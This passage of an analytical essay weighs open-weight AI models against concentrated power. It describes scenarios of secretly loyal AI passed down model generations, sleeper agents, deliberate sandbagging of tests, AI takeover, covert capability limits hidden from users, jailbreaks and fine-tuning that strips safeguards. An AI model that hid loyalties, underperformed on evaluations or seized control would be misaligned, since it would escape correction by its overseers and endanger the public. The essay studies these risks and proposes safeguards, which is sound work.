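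Hardly anyone owns such a machine, but many people can rent one. On 30 July 2026, Spheron charged about $46 an hour for eight B300s and $93 for 32 H100s. At $46 an hour, an eight-hour day costs about $370 and a year of continuous use about $400,000. A determined amateur can afford the day, and a medium-sized company or a criminal gang can rent the machine all year. These are "spot" prices, so the provider can take the machines back at short notice. They also change quickly, and the H100 price doubled in one afternoon while Spheron was preparing its guide. More dependable machines cost more. Sixteen of Nvidia's B200 chips at the listed rate of $7.50 an hour each would cost over $1 million a year.

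Renting computers therefore removes most of the cost barrier, but it gives their owner some control over who uses them. A cloud company can refuse a customer, and a government can order it to. If a government does, taking the weights elsewhere helps only if there is a provider the order doesn't cover.

Renting also leaves a large gap in how many copies people can run. A company with 100,000 B300s could run 12,500 copies of K3 at once, each on its own server, while the amateur runs one. The copies may also work at very different speeds. K3 produced 5.8 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for a single user in one documented set-up with 32 H100s, and about 423 on Nvidia's newer GB300 systems with additional software to speed it up. If AI systems come to do much of the work that people now do, someone with thousands of fast copies will be able to get far more done than someone with one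 slow copy, even though publishing the weights gives both the same quality of worker. One copy may still be enough to check a government's claims or to find the weaknesses in one's own network.

### What a lag of four months means

The best open models are also somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, combines many tests into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. An earlier estimate of its was three months. Both estimates predate Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open.

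The four-month lag may be an underestimate. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post adds that companies hosting open models sometimes run them badly, which may account for part of the larger gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

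A more basic problem is that power depends on what one side can do that the other cannot, and a lag in months doesn't measure that. If the frontier rises by 15 index points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of 5 points. At three times that rate, the same lag would be a gap of 15 points.

The present gap between open and closed models is larger than steady progress would imply, probably because models improve in jumps. Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example of such a jump, using a different index. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model had first reached only 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model scored 60. Estimates for single models are also rough. Epoch AI gives the open model Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a plausible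 range from about 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap.

Differences in index points also don't translate directly into differences in power. An eight-point gap might mean slightly better reports, or it might mean that one company can find software flaws that nobody else can. These comparisons mostly cover released models, and a laboratory may use a stronger model internally for months before anyone outside can test it.

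The lag could matter much more once AI systems do most of the research that produces new AI systems. If the amount of useful research a laboratory's AI can do doubles every year, a rival four months behind has about 79 per cent of the leader's capacity and could reasonably hope to catch up. If it doubles every month, the same four-month lag leaves the rival with about 6 per cent.

Open weights would help the followers somewhat, because everyone could use the latest published model for research. But AI research also requires chips for experiments, and the leader probably has more of them. Followers also learn from the leader's products, partly by distillation, and a laboratory that is using its best model to design the next one has a good reason to stop selling access. The lag might then grow in months as well as in points. This is uncertain, because research could run into limits that extra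 AI labour does not remove, in which case the leader would slow down while others caught up. But a four-month lag is reassuring only as long as progress stays near its present speed. If AI speeds up AI research, open weights are not a reliable way to prevent a large lead, and concentrated power would be most dangerous when the leader is far ahead.

### How much people use open models

Supporters of open weights often say that three companies hold 88 per cent of the enterprise market. Kostanyan repeats the figure and links to its source, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. For the report, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies. They asked what share of the company's AI work each model did, weighted the answers by business size and compared the results with published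 accounts. They estimated that Anthropic had 40 per cent, OpenAI 27 and Google 21, for a total of 88.

Menlo Ventures owns part of Anthropic, as the report discloses, and TechBriefly (2025) reports that it invested in several funding rounds. The firm therefore has an interest in showing Anthropic in first place, which is a reason to be careful with the 40 per cent figure. It is less clear that this distorts the total for all three, though an investor in a closed laboratory also gains if closed models look dominant. Kostanyan's employer also gains from that total, because the number makes open models look necessary.

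What the 88 per cent counts is a bigger problem than who produced it. Tully and colleagues describe it as a share of usage in one place and of spending in another. Open models are much cheaper, so they can do a lot of work and still account for little of the spending. The survey also leaves out consumers and every company outside the United States. Estimates from other samples differ widely:

| Source | What it covers | Share of open models |
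|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | American companies, late 2025 | 11% |
| Linux Foundation, cited by Ramakrishnan | Traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models | About 20% of usage, 4% of revenue |
| Mozilla, cited by Krikorian | "The world's AI work" | About a third of usage, 4% of revenue |

Estimates of individual companies' shares vary even more. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put Anthropic's share at 32 per cent. A few months later Langfuse (2025), which sells software for monitoring AI applications, put it at 7.3 per cent in its own data and found that smaller providers were gaining. Langfuse's users and Menlo's respondents are different kinds of customer, and neither group represents all customers.

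The changes in Menlo's figures may be more informative than their levels. Between 2023 and 2025, the combined share of the three companies rose from 69 to 88 per cent, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27. Customers could clearly leave the market leader, but they mostly went to another closed provider. Among these American customers, the share of open models fell from 19 to 11 per cent in a year.

Ramakrishnan cites research on about 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, in which American companies lost ground to Chinese laboratories, community groups and independent developers. This suggests that open weights have spread influence between countries and to many small groups. But downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, while someone else downloads ten and never uses them. In a survey of 1,410 developers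 by Mozilla and SlashData, 79 per cent of those adding AI to their products used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones. Of the teams using open models, only 51 per cent got as far as a working product, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. Evidently many people can use open models but find closed ones easier.

### Revenue, and the speed of the frontier

Open weights might also limit the leading laboratories by reducing their income. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in a June 2026 essay that Willison quotes that training a frontier model is enormously expensive. A laboratory earns back a significant part of the cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink. Ball was objecting to government delays, which use up those months, but his reasoning applies to open weights too. If a free model of the same quality appears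 after four months, the laboratory has less time to charge a high price and less money for its next model, so the frontier advances more slowly.

This would be unusually good news for someone who fears both misaligned AI and concentrated power, because openness would weaken the leaders and slow the race at the same time. There is little evidence that it happens. In the OpenRouter data, closed models cost about six times as much per request as comparable open ones and still collected 96 per cent of the revenue. Tully and colleagues find that people who use AI for programming, the largest business use, care little about price. Laboratories can also raise money from investors who are betting on later profits. A laboratory that has only four months to earn its money back may respond by shortening its safety tests, as teams do in the race model when their lead shrinks. It could also keep its best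 model for its own use, and then the public could not even rent it.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on safety at OpenAI, cares more about the outcome of AI development than its speed. In *All Watched Over*, on the blog Windows on Theory, he recalls the hobbyists of the 1970s who wanted to replace large computers from companies like IBM with small machines that anyone could own. He wants AI to be similarly decentralised and writes that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", including the AI itself. He thinks America's weakness in open weights and growing restrictions on closed models are among the trends that make decentralisation less likely.

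But Barak also points out that the history may not repeat itself, because personal computers spread power by becoming small and cheap, whereas the best AI systems are getting larger and more expensive. He believes people and legislators can still choose a decentralised future, and he compares the task to the American system of checks and balances. Published weights are one of those checks, but if he is right about costs, they cannot be the largest one. He does not say in the essay what the others would be. He is right that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedoms, and that trying for perfect safety would be a mistake, but someone who wants to restrict only the most dangerous models can agree with both points.

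### Meta's reversals

All of these benefits depend on someone continuing to publish good models. Alderson warned that people were taking the supply of open models for granted. When he wrote, Meta was keeping Muse Spark closed, although its Llama models had been the best-known open models for years. He noted that Alibaba was also offering some models only as a service and that several developers had tightened their licences. Meta then published Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Alderson was too pessimistic about Meta, but the reversal supports his main point, because Meta made both decisions for its own reasons and the people who depended on its models had no say in them.

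Users kept access to the earlier Llama models, but Meta published no major successor in the eight months after Llama 4 appeared in April 2025. Tully and colleagues name the lack of a successor as one reason for the falling share of open models in American companies. An old model loses value as better ones appear, so the right to keep it forever is weak protection against whoever has the new one.

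Some publishers have steadier motives. Nvidia, which published its Nemotron 3 Ultra model in June 2026, will presumably keep releasing models as long as this helps it sell chips. Chinese laboratories have published partly because their government encourages it and because they lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. Several publishers with different motives are safer to rely on than Meta alone, but each of them could stop, and a single serious incident might persuade many to stop at once. DeepSeek's release policy already allows it to withhold its strongest models. A developer also has the most to gain from keeping a model private when it is furthest ahead. Anyone who counts on open weights to keep power dispersed therefore needs a reason for somebody to publish the next frontier model, such as public funding or a legal duty.

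## How a small group could take lasting power with AI, and how bad that would be

Howard argued that people with full access to AI would pull further and further ahead of everyone else, but he didn't explain how they would get from having better AI to ruling a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) tries to explain this. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change society.

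They are writing about future AI that would beat the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuasion, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. A coup could rely on AI that openly obeys one person, on AI that secretly does, or on a few people having far better AI than anyone else. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. They call the risk alarmingly high but give no probability, and they argue mostly from imagined scenarios because nobody has tried a coup like this.

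### Soldiers and officials who never refuse

Even a dictator needs people to drive the tanks, guard the prisons and collect the taxes, and these people sometimes refuse. Forethought notes that soldiers have often disobeyed orders to take part in coups. It also cites the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals helped turn the public against Nixon, and he resigned the following August.

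AI could remove this check without anyone planning a coup at the start. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers because it fears falling behind a rival. The head of state, who commands the armed forces, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. Later he gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out. He may not need to control the whole army, since some past coups needed only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other units from intervening.

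Such an attempt could fail at several points. Armies are cautious about autonomous weapons, and courts, legislators and engineers would press for machines that obey the law. Leaders also sometimes limit their own power, as George Washington did by not seeking a third term. However, Forethought expects much less scrutiny during a war or an emergency, and a head of state's request for obedient machines would sound fairly normal.

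Forethought suggests that junior officers should each command a small group of machines, so that a general would have to go through human subordinates to move many of them. Alternatively, any order to a large group of machines could require approval from several people. Autonomous weapons could also be banned from firing on their own country's citizens, and each could have an off switch that works whatever the AI does. Forethought admits that a determined president could abolish many of these rules, but hopes that doing so would have serious downsides for the president, and that most leaders only consider a coup when they see an easy opportunity.

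Telling the machines to obey the law also leaves open who decides what the law means. If they follow the intentions of the people who wrote their instructions, those people have too much power. If they defer to a committee, the committee can stage the coup. A supreme court cannot do this today because soldiers would ignore a ruling that made the judges rulers of the country, but perfectly deferential machines would obey it. If the machines interpret the law for themselves, somebody may find a loophole. Forethought's main advice is to test them on an enormous number of strange cases before deploying them.

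Wide access to AI would not help much against an openly obedient army, because citizens who downloaded the model that flies the army's drones would still have no drones. Open weights might even remove an obstacle. A company with a closed model can refuse to supply a general who wants an obedient one, but he can download an open model and train it to stop refusing orders without anyone's permission.

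### Loyalties that nobody can see

A secretly loyal AI would do its job well while covertly serving someone else. Forethought considers the head of an AI company the most likely person to create one. He could replace his researchers with AI systems that follow his instructions, then tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors. Eventually the army could buy the company's systems, test them and find nothing wrong. The systems would then turn on the government when he chose.

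There is no historical case of an AI model with a secret loyalty, but researchers have shown part of this in experiments by training "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they can act on them. Forethought concedes that the deception in such models is basic and easy to discover. Giving a major model a secret loyalty would also take so much technical work today that colleagues would probably notice. Forethought expects both obstacles to shrink once AI systems do the research, because the work would no longer require many people.

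The plan depends on concealment staying ahead of detection through years of tests and retraining, and detection methods will improve too. It also needs AI systems that do exactly what the plotter wants. If he gets this wrong, he may put the army under the control of systems that only pretend to be loyal. Forethought acknowledges that such a coup might succeed only until the AI systems took power for themselves.

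To prevent hidden loyalties, Forethought recommends that independent auditors examine models, their training data and their training code. Different human teams should control different stages of development, even after AI could do all of them. A company should also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store it in several places, to let people check whether anyone has changed the weights. If the army bought AI systems from several unrelated developers, the systems could monitor one another, and no single corrupt supplier would control everything.

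Open weights would help if the army used a published model, since thousands of outsiders could check it for a hidden loyalty. But outsiders can learn much less without the training data, and an army is likely to use its own secret version. Having several capable developers probably helps more, whether or not they publish anything, because one company can then check another's work with equally good tools.

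### Capabilities that nobody else has

If everyone had equally good AI, a small group would struggle to take over a country because others could use theirs to resist. But Forethought expects access to become more unequal. The cost of developing a frontier model has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, so fewer organisations may be able to compete. Governments might also merge projects to keep secrets from rivals. And a company whose AI does all its research could quickly get far ahead of the others. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI starts doing all the research. A four-month lag, roughly that of the best open models in early 2026, would then mean a gap in capability as large as that between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

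The leading company could also give fewer of its own employees access to its models. Many employees can now use versions that have few safeguards, but the company may restrict its most dangerous systems, and it will need fewer researchers once AI does their work. The chief executive could still demand unmonitored access, and could even have the model deliberately do badly in tests so that nobody outside the company knew how capable it was.

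With this advantage, a few people could design new weapons or hack into an army's existing robots. They could also use it to plan political campaigns and find weaknesses in the constitution. The political route has the clearest precedent, because elected leaders in several countries have gradually weakened the institutions meant to limit them.

The evidence that access will narrow is mixed. Forethought counts four groups that trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty that have done so since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has also fallen by about two-thirds a year, and thieves may steal the best models' weights. Forethought thinks these trends are weaker than those towards concentration. Even plotters with exclusive access would need a factory to make their own weapons, and a factory is harder to hide than a computer program.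 Forethought therefore wants governments to watch any plant that could quickly switch to making military robots.

Wide access helps most against this danger, because nobody has exclusive use of a model that everyone can download. But a company can publish last year's model while keeping this year's private. People with the same weights are also unequal if one has a hundred thousand times as many chips, which Forethought warns about too.

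Forethought recommends sharing some AI capabilities more widely than others. It would make planning and strategy tools widely available, give hacking tools first to people who protect critical systems, and keep military capabilities under several government bodies. It would share capabilities that the public cannot safely have with auditors, company boards, legislators from all parties and some foreign governments. This would give much of the protection of open weights without arming terrorists. However, somebody has to choose the trusted parties, and a government planning a coup would choose its allies.

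Forethought also advises against a single national AI project unless other dangers make one necessary. It accepts that such a project could reduce racing and make theft harder, but argues that nobody outside the project would have the skill to check it.

### Who cut off whom in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic was involved in three disputes over who may use the strongest models and for what, two of them with the American government. The first was with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The department responded by declaring the company a "supply-chain risk" on national security grounds.

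Anthropic refused a powerful customer, much as officials and soldiers have sometimes refused orders. Forethought wants more of this, and recommends contracts that let both the company and the government veto dangerous uses. The dispute shows that a closed developer can withhold its product from the strongest army in the world, and that the army can punish it for doing so. But the refusal mattered only to the extent that the department lacked a good substitute, and if Anthropic had published its weights, it would have had nothing to withhold. The dispute was also far from a coup, since nobody was trying to remove a government, though an obedient army would need surveillance and autonomous weapons.

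The second dispute was about research. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with built-in limits, hidden from users, that stopped outsiders from using it to develop frontier AI. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on 10 June that Anthropic had dropped the secrecy after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The limits themselves were still in place two days later, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. Anthropic's own staff used Fable and its less restricted sibling, Mythos, to automate much of their research.

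Anthropic said it imposed the limits to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode America's advantage. Transformer adds that the company may also not want to help competitors catch up, or may want a lead large enough to let it pause later and work on safety. An outsider cannot tell these motives apart, because an honest company and a power-hungry one would impose the same limits. Transformer concludes that the motive matters less than who makes the decision.

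This is a small example of exclusive access, since only the people who made the best tool for building the next model could use it for that purpose. The hidden version was also an example of a developer giving a model instructions that users could not see, although the instructions were to withhold help, not to serve a plotter. Rival laboratories still had strong models, and the public could use Fable for nearly everything else. The limits would be much more worrying if Anthropic were years ahead.

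The third dispute was over the export order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived on the afternoon of 12 June and also covered Mythos 5. It applied to foreigners living in the United States and even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched off both models that evening. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

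The administration said it feared that hostile actors would "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic said the letter gave no details. It believed the order was based on a narrow trick, asking Fable to read a piece of software and fix its flaws, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic argued that no company could release a new model under that standard. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

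The government's worry had some basis. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. But Transformer reported the same day that researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute had got past some of Fable's safeguards within hours and come close to a universal jailbreak within days. That still doesn't explain why the letter gave no details, or why an American criminal would be less dangerous than a foreign engineer at Anthropic.

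In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether, and both models returned the next day. Bove reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. He adds that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to avoid another dispute.

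The order showed that the American government can cut off access to the world's most advanced AI with a letter, for its allies' citizens as well as its rivals', and that a company worth nearly $1 trillion will comply within hours. Users with downloaded weights would have kept their access. But the order was far from a seizure of power. The government acted in public under export law, people could use other models in the meantime, and the government backed down in less than three weeks. It is more troubling that for several days federal agencies could use a model that the general public could not. That model, Mythos, had always been restricted to selected users, so this changed little in June 2026. With AI as powerful as Forethought imagines, a similar order could give a government exclusive access when it mattered most.

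### A human ruler or a misaligned AI

Anyone willing to accept more of one of these dangers to reduce the other has to ask how bad each would be. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) doubts the common assumption that rule by a human, even a terrible one, is better than rule by a machine with aims of its own. He calls the essay a rough research note and says he is only leaning towards its conclusion.

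Davidson starts by comparing ordinary humans with ordinary AI systems. Evolution favored people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and they often still benefit from it. Developers reward AI systems for seeming helpful and kind, and can watch them much more closely than anyone watches a child. Davidson finds current models nicer, more patient and more honest than most people. If that continues, a randomly chosen AI would have better values than a randomly chosen person.

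But an AI that has seized power is unlikely to be typical, since its takeover suggests that something went wrong in its training. Davidson also thinks that people know much less about what future AI systems will want than about what humans want, which makes the problem worse. In an example with invented numbers, each possible ruler gets a score for how good its values are, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the humans who do so average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6, so the AI systems that seize power are worse on average even though AI systems as a whole are better.

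Davidson argues that this calculation is too pessimistic about AI, because bad aims are not the main reason to seize power. Someone with excellent aims might also do it if they were willing to break the law or override other people. An AI takeover would therefore mainly show that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, and they might still have partly succeeded in giving it decent values.

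Davidson also expects human usurpers to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and he thinks humans are more likely than an AI to hurt people out of revenge or for pleasure. But a completely secure ruler has less reason to be cruel, so some might improve once they had won. Davidson also worries that a human ruler would make enormous mistakes that a smarter AI would avoid, though he admits that a human who took AI advice could avoid them too.

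The weakest part of the argument, as Davidson recognizes, is the step from today's chatbots to the systems that could take over. Developers increasingly train models on tasks that a computer can score, such as writing software, and this training rewards success more than kindness. A system whose most basic drives came from such training might fill the future with things worthless to people.

*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* drew many replies when Davidson posted it on the forum LessWrong, and several said that the comparison depends entirely on how difficult alignment is. If alignment is easy, an AI that takes over may be fairly kind. If it is hard, a capable system will behave well in training whatever its aims, because good behaviour gets it through training, so that behaviour is little evidence of what it would do with power. On that view, a takeover should not change anyone's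 opinion of the AI, since its aims were always likely to be bad.

Davidson also wrote that AI systems will probably pursue goals people can recognise, because humans and machines divide the world into similar concepts. One commenter replied that models often learn something other than what their trainers meant. For example, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Researchers could work out that mistake, but the commenter expects the goals of more complex systems to be much harder to understand. He admits he has no strong evidence for this.

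The same commenter thought an AI was much more likely than a person to wipe out humanity, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead. Most of what people want involves other people, even if a tyrant only wants them to fear him. Another commenter replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler needed Germans to fight and work for him. If he could have replaced anyone with a machine, this commenter argued, he might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity, and the survivors would have been so powerless that the result would hardly have differed from extinction.

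I find it hard to accept that last step, and the exchange doesn't establish how often human rulers would behave like this.

Five per cent of humanity is still 400 million people, who could have children and might one day be free. A better reply from Davidson's supporters was that a human ruler could deliberately cause suffering on a scale that some people would consider worse than extinction.

It also matters which human takes over. One commenter pointed out that if a laboratory secures its weights badly, whoever is ruthless enough to steal them may end up in control. Elected officials or a company board might be much better, though Davidson gives reasons to distrust any of them who would seize power. He compares takeovers on the assumption that one has happened, and doesn't estimate which kind is more likely.

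### What would make it permanent

Every dictatorship so far has relied on people who could desert it, and every dictator is mortal. Rule by a few could last indefinitely only if AI closed off the usual ways it ends, and Forethought describes how that might happen. If AI does the work, strikes and civil disobedience lose their force. The ruler can also use AI to replace the allies who helped him take over, so nobody close to him can stage another coup. If AI progress is very fast, his country may become so dominant that no foreign power can defeat him. After he dies, AI systems could continue to pursue his goals.

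In the replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one person found it reassuring that human rulers need sleep and affection, have one body that others can harm, and leave heirs who may be kinder. Another answered that a ruler with very powerful AI might have superhuman bodyguards and perhaps never die. Nobody knows whether AI systems could keep to one person's aims for centuries, or whether a small ruling group would stay united. A secure ruler could also decide to give some power back.

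Small differences in how secure the ruler is would greatly change how long his rule is likely to last. If his rule has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 500 years. If the yearly chance is one in ten thousand, it has about a 95 per cent chance of lasting that long.

Extinction is permanent, while a tyrant's rule might end, and this is the best reason to think extinction is worse. The reason gets weaker as the ruler removes more of the ways his rule could end. If his rule is permanent, the survivors' descendants will never regain their freedom, and the comparison depends on what their lives are like. An AI takeover might not kill everyone, but any survivors would have to win back control from something far more capable than they are. Someone who expects a tyranny to collapse within a few centuries should fear extinction much more, but someone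 who expects it to be cruel and to last for millions of years may not. Any calculation that weighs the two risks against each other has to put a number on how much worse one outcome is than the other.

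## What releasing weights adds to the danger

The question of whether a tyrant or a misaligned AI would be worse matters to this dispute only if publishing weights changes the likelihood of either. Defenders of open weights often say that a release adds little danger because criminals already have search engines, textbooks and other models. Testing this claim about marginal risk requires deciding what to compare the release with.

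### Measuring what a release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step method for assessing how much harm open models add. An analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then describes how much of this harm happens without open models and what already protects people from it. For example, an open model can write a convincing scam email, but spam filters stop many such emails whether a person or a machine wrote them. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and lists the assumptions behind the answer.

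Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. As they point out, an incomplete study can still be right, but it doesn't show that open models made things worse. They did find clear added harm from open image models, which people have adapted to make sexual images of real individuals without their consent. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

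How much danger a release adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. A capable open model may add a lot to what an attacker could do with the internet alone. It adds less if the attacker could have tricked a closed model into helping, and almost nothing if an equally capable open model is already available. Developers naturally like the last comparison, but it hides the total risk added by a series of releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each looks acceptable.

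Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 1 per cent a year, and a regulator permits any release that raises it by no more than a tenth of its current level. The first release can raise it to 1.1 per cent, and the second to 1.21 per cent. If every release raises it by the full amount allowed, the yearly chance is about 2.6 per cent after ten releases and 6.7 per cent after twenty, although each release passed the test.

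A single developer can still sensibly ask how much risk its own release would add, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equivalent one is already public. A government that can regulate every developer should also ask how much total risk it will accept.

### Whether safeguards survive release

After release, any protection has to be in the model itself, usually as training to refuse dangerous requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already altered thousands of open text models specifically to disable such safeguards. Casper and colleagues think enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so designers can only hope to make this expensive.

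Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that a model never learns it and therefore cannot reveal it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Software searched every document for terms connected with dangerous biology. In the stricter version, it discarded everything it flagged, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training data. In a milder version, a second program checked the documents flagged in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back.

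The team then tested the models with questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons. The filtered models scored much lower than an unfiltered model, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted deliberate retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as models could withstand when the team added safeguards only after the main training.

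O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not much. They think the harder part for an attacker may be collecting good expert text, since relatively harmless test material cost over $200,000 to make. Their filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody supplied, though a person who already has the information needs the model less. Filtering also seems to work better for specialised knowledge than for general behaviour, such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. It is unclear whether it could work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

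OpenAI had less success with filtering when it built gpt-oss. It removed some hazardous text and roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found no clear difference in biological skill between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. This may be because halving the material is a much weaker measure than removing it. Casper and colleagues conclude that whether filtering works probably depends on the details, which developers often don't publish.

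Wallace and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, and could modify the model but not build one like it. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to make private versions that were as capable as possible in biology and hacking. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's threshold for concern, which it calls "High" capability, when it gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

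The biology version scored below o3, an earlier closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High capability threshold, on all but one of the company's own tests. The biology version was slightly better than the best open models of the time. The hacking version improved very little, and without hints every model failed every exercise in a simulated computer network. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model did not reach High capability in either area.

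This is a much better test than asking the original model dangerous questions and counting its refusals. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and two of its choices could skew the comparison in opposite directions. It gave the rival open models no extra training, so the comparison probably understates how dangerous they were and overstates what gpt-oss added. In biology, it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that never refused. That is a reasonable way to estimate the most an attacker could get from o3, but if o3's safeguards stop some attackers, the comparison understates what gpt-oss adds. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High capability if progress continued, and they too warned that a series of small steps could get there.

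Filtering removes some knowledge that scientists need to design vaccines. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, therefore tried to put dangerous knowledge in parts of the model that a developer can detach. Amodei called this work by AE Studio and Anthropic promising in Anthropic's answer to the open letter. The researchers added a small module for each sensitive subject to each layer of a network. During training, virology text always changed the virology modules but only sometimes changed the shared part of the network, so most of what the model learned about virology ended up in those modules. A developer could sell the complete model to trusted laboratories and publish the weights without the virology modules.

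The researchers tried this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run did about as well as five separate runs on filtered data, with a fifth of the compute. The modular approach also worked better than filtering when the labels on the training data were incomplete. With half the labels missing, a filtered model predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through training, while the modular model did only as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through.

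Some of that sixty per cent is probably general skill with language, which helps a model predict text on any subject, rather than knowledge of virology. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the removal was more thorough in larger models. But Kimi K3 is more than 500 times larger than the largest of these, and nobody knows whether the trend continues that far. The experiments measured how well the models predicted text, which may not show how much they could help an attacker. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They call the work preliminary, and Anthropic had not applied the method to its commercial models when they announced it.

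If the method works at full scale, it could make many open releases safer. It would also give the developer and its chosen customers abilities that the public version lacks. Most people would probably accept this for virology, but a developer could just as easily remove the ability to do AI research, which would matter a great deal to anyone worried about concentrated power.

### Novices in a laboratory

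Most tests of biological risk consist of questions put to a model, but an attacker also has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps with that work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how someone makes a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet, which provided the baseline needed to measure marginal risk. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

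Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent. It also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though anything from a slight disadvantage to a 2.6-fold gain was plausible.

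With only nine successes in total, the main result cannot rule out that AI doubled a novice's chances, but it makes a very large effect unlikely for the models of the time. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users became less convinced over the eight weeks that AI was helping them. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

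Mistakes like these are the main reason to be careful about applying the trial's results to later models. A newer model that gets the sequences right might remove an obstacle that stopped many participants, or they might still fail because their main problem was poor lab technique. The trial cannot distinguish these possibilities. It also studied only novices working alone, so it provides little evidence about what a trained biologist could do with the same help.

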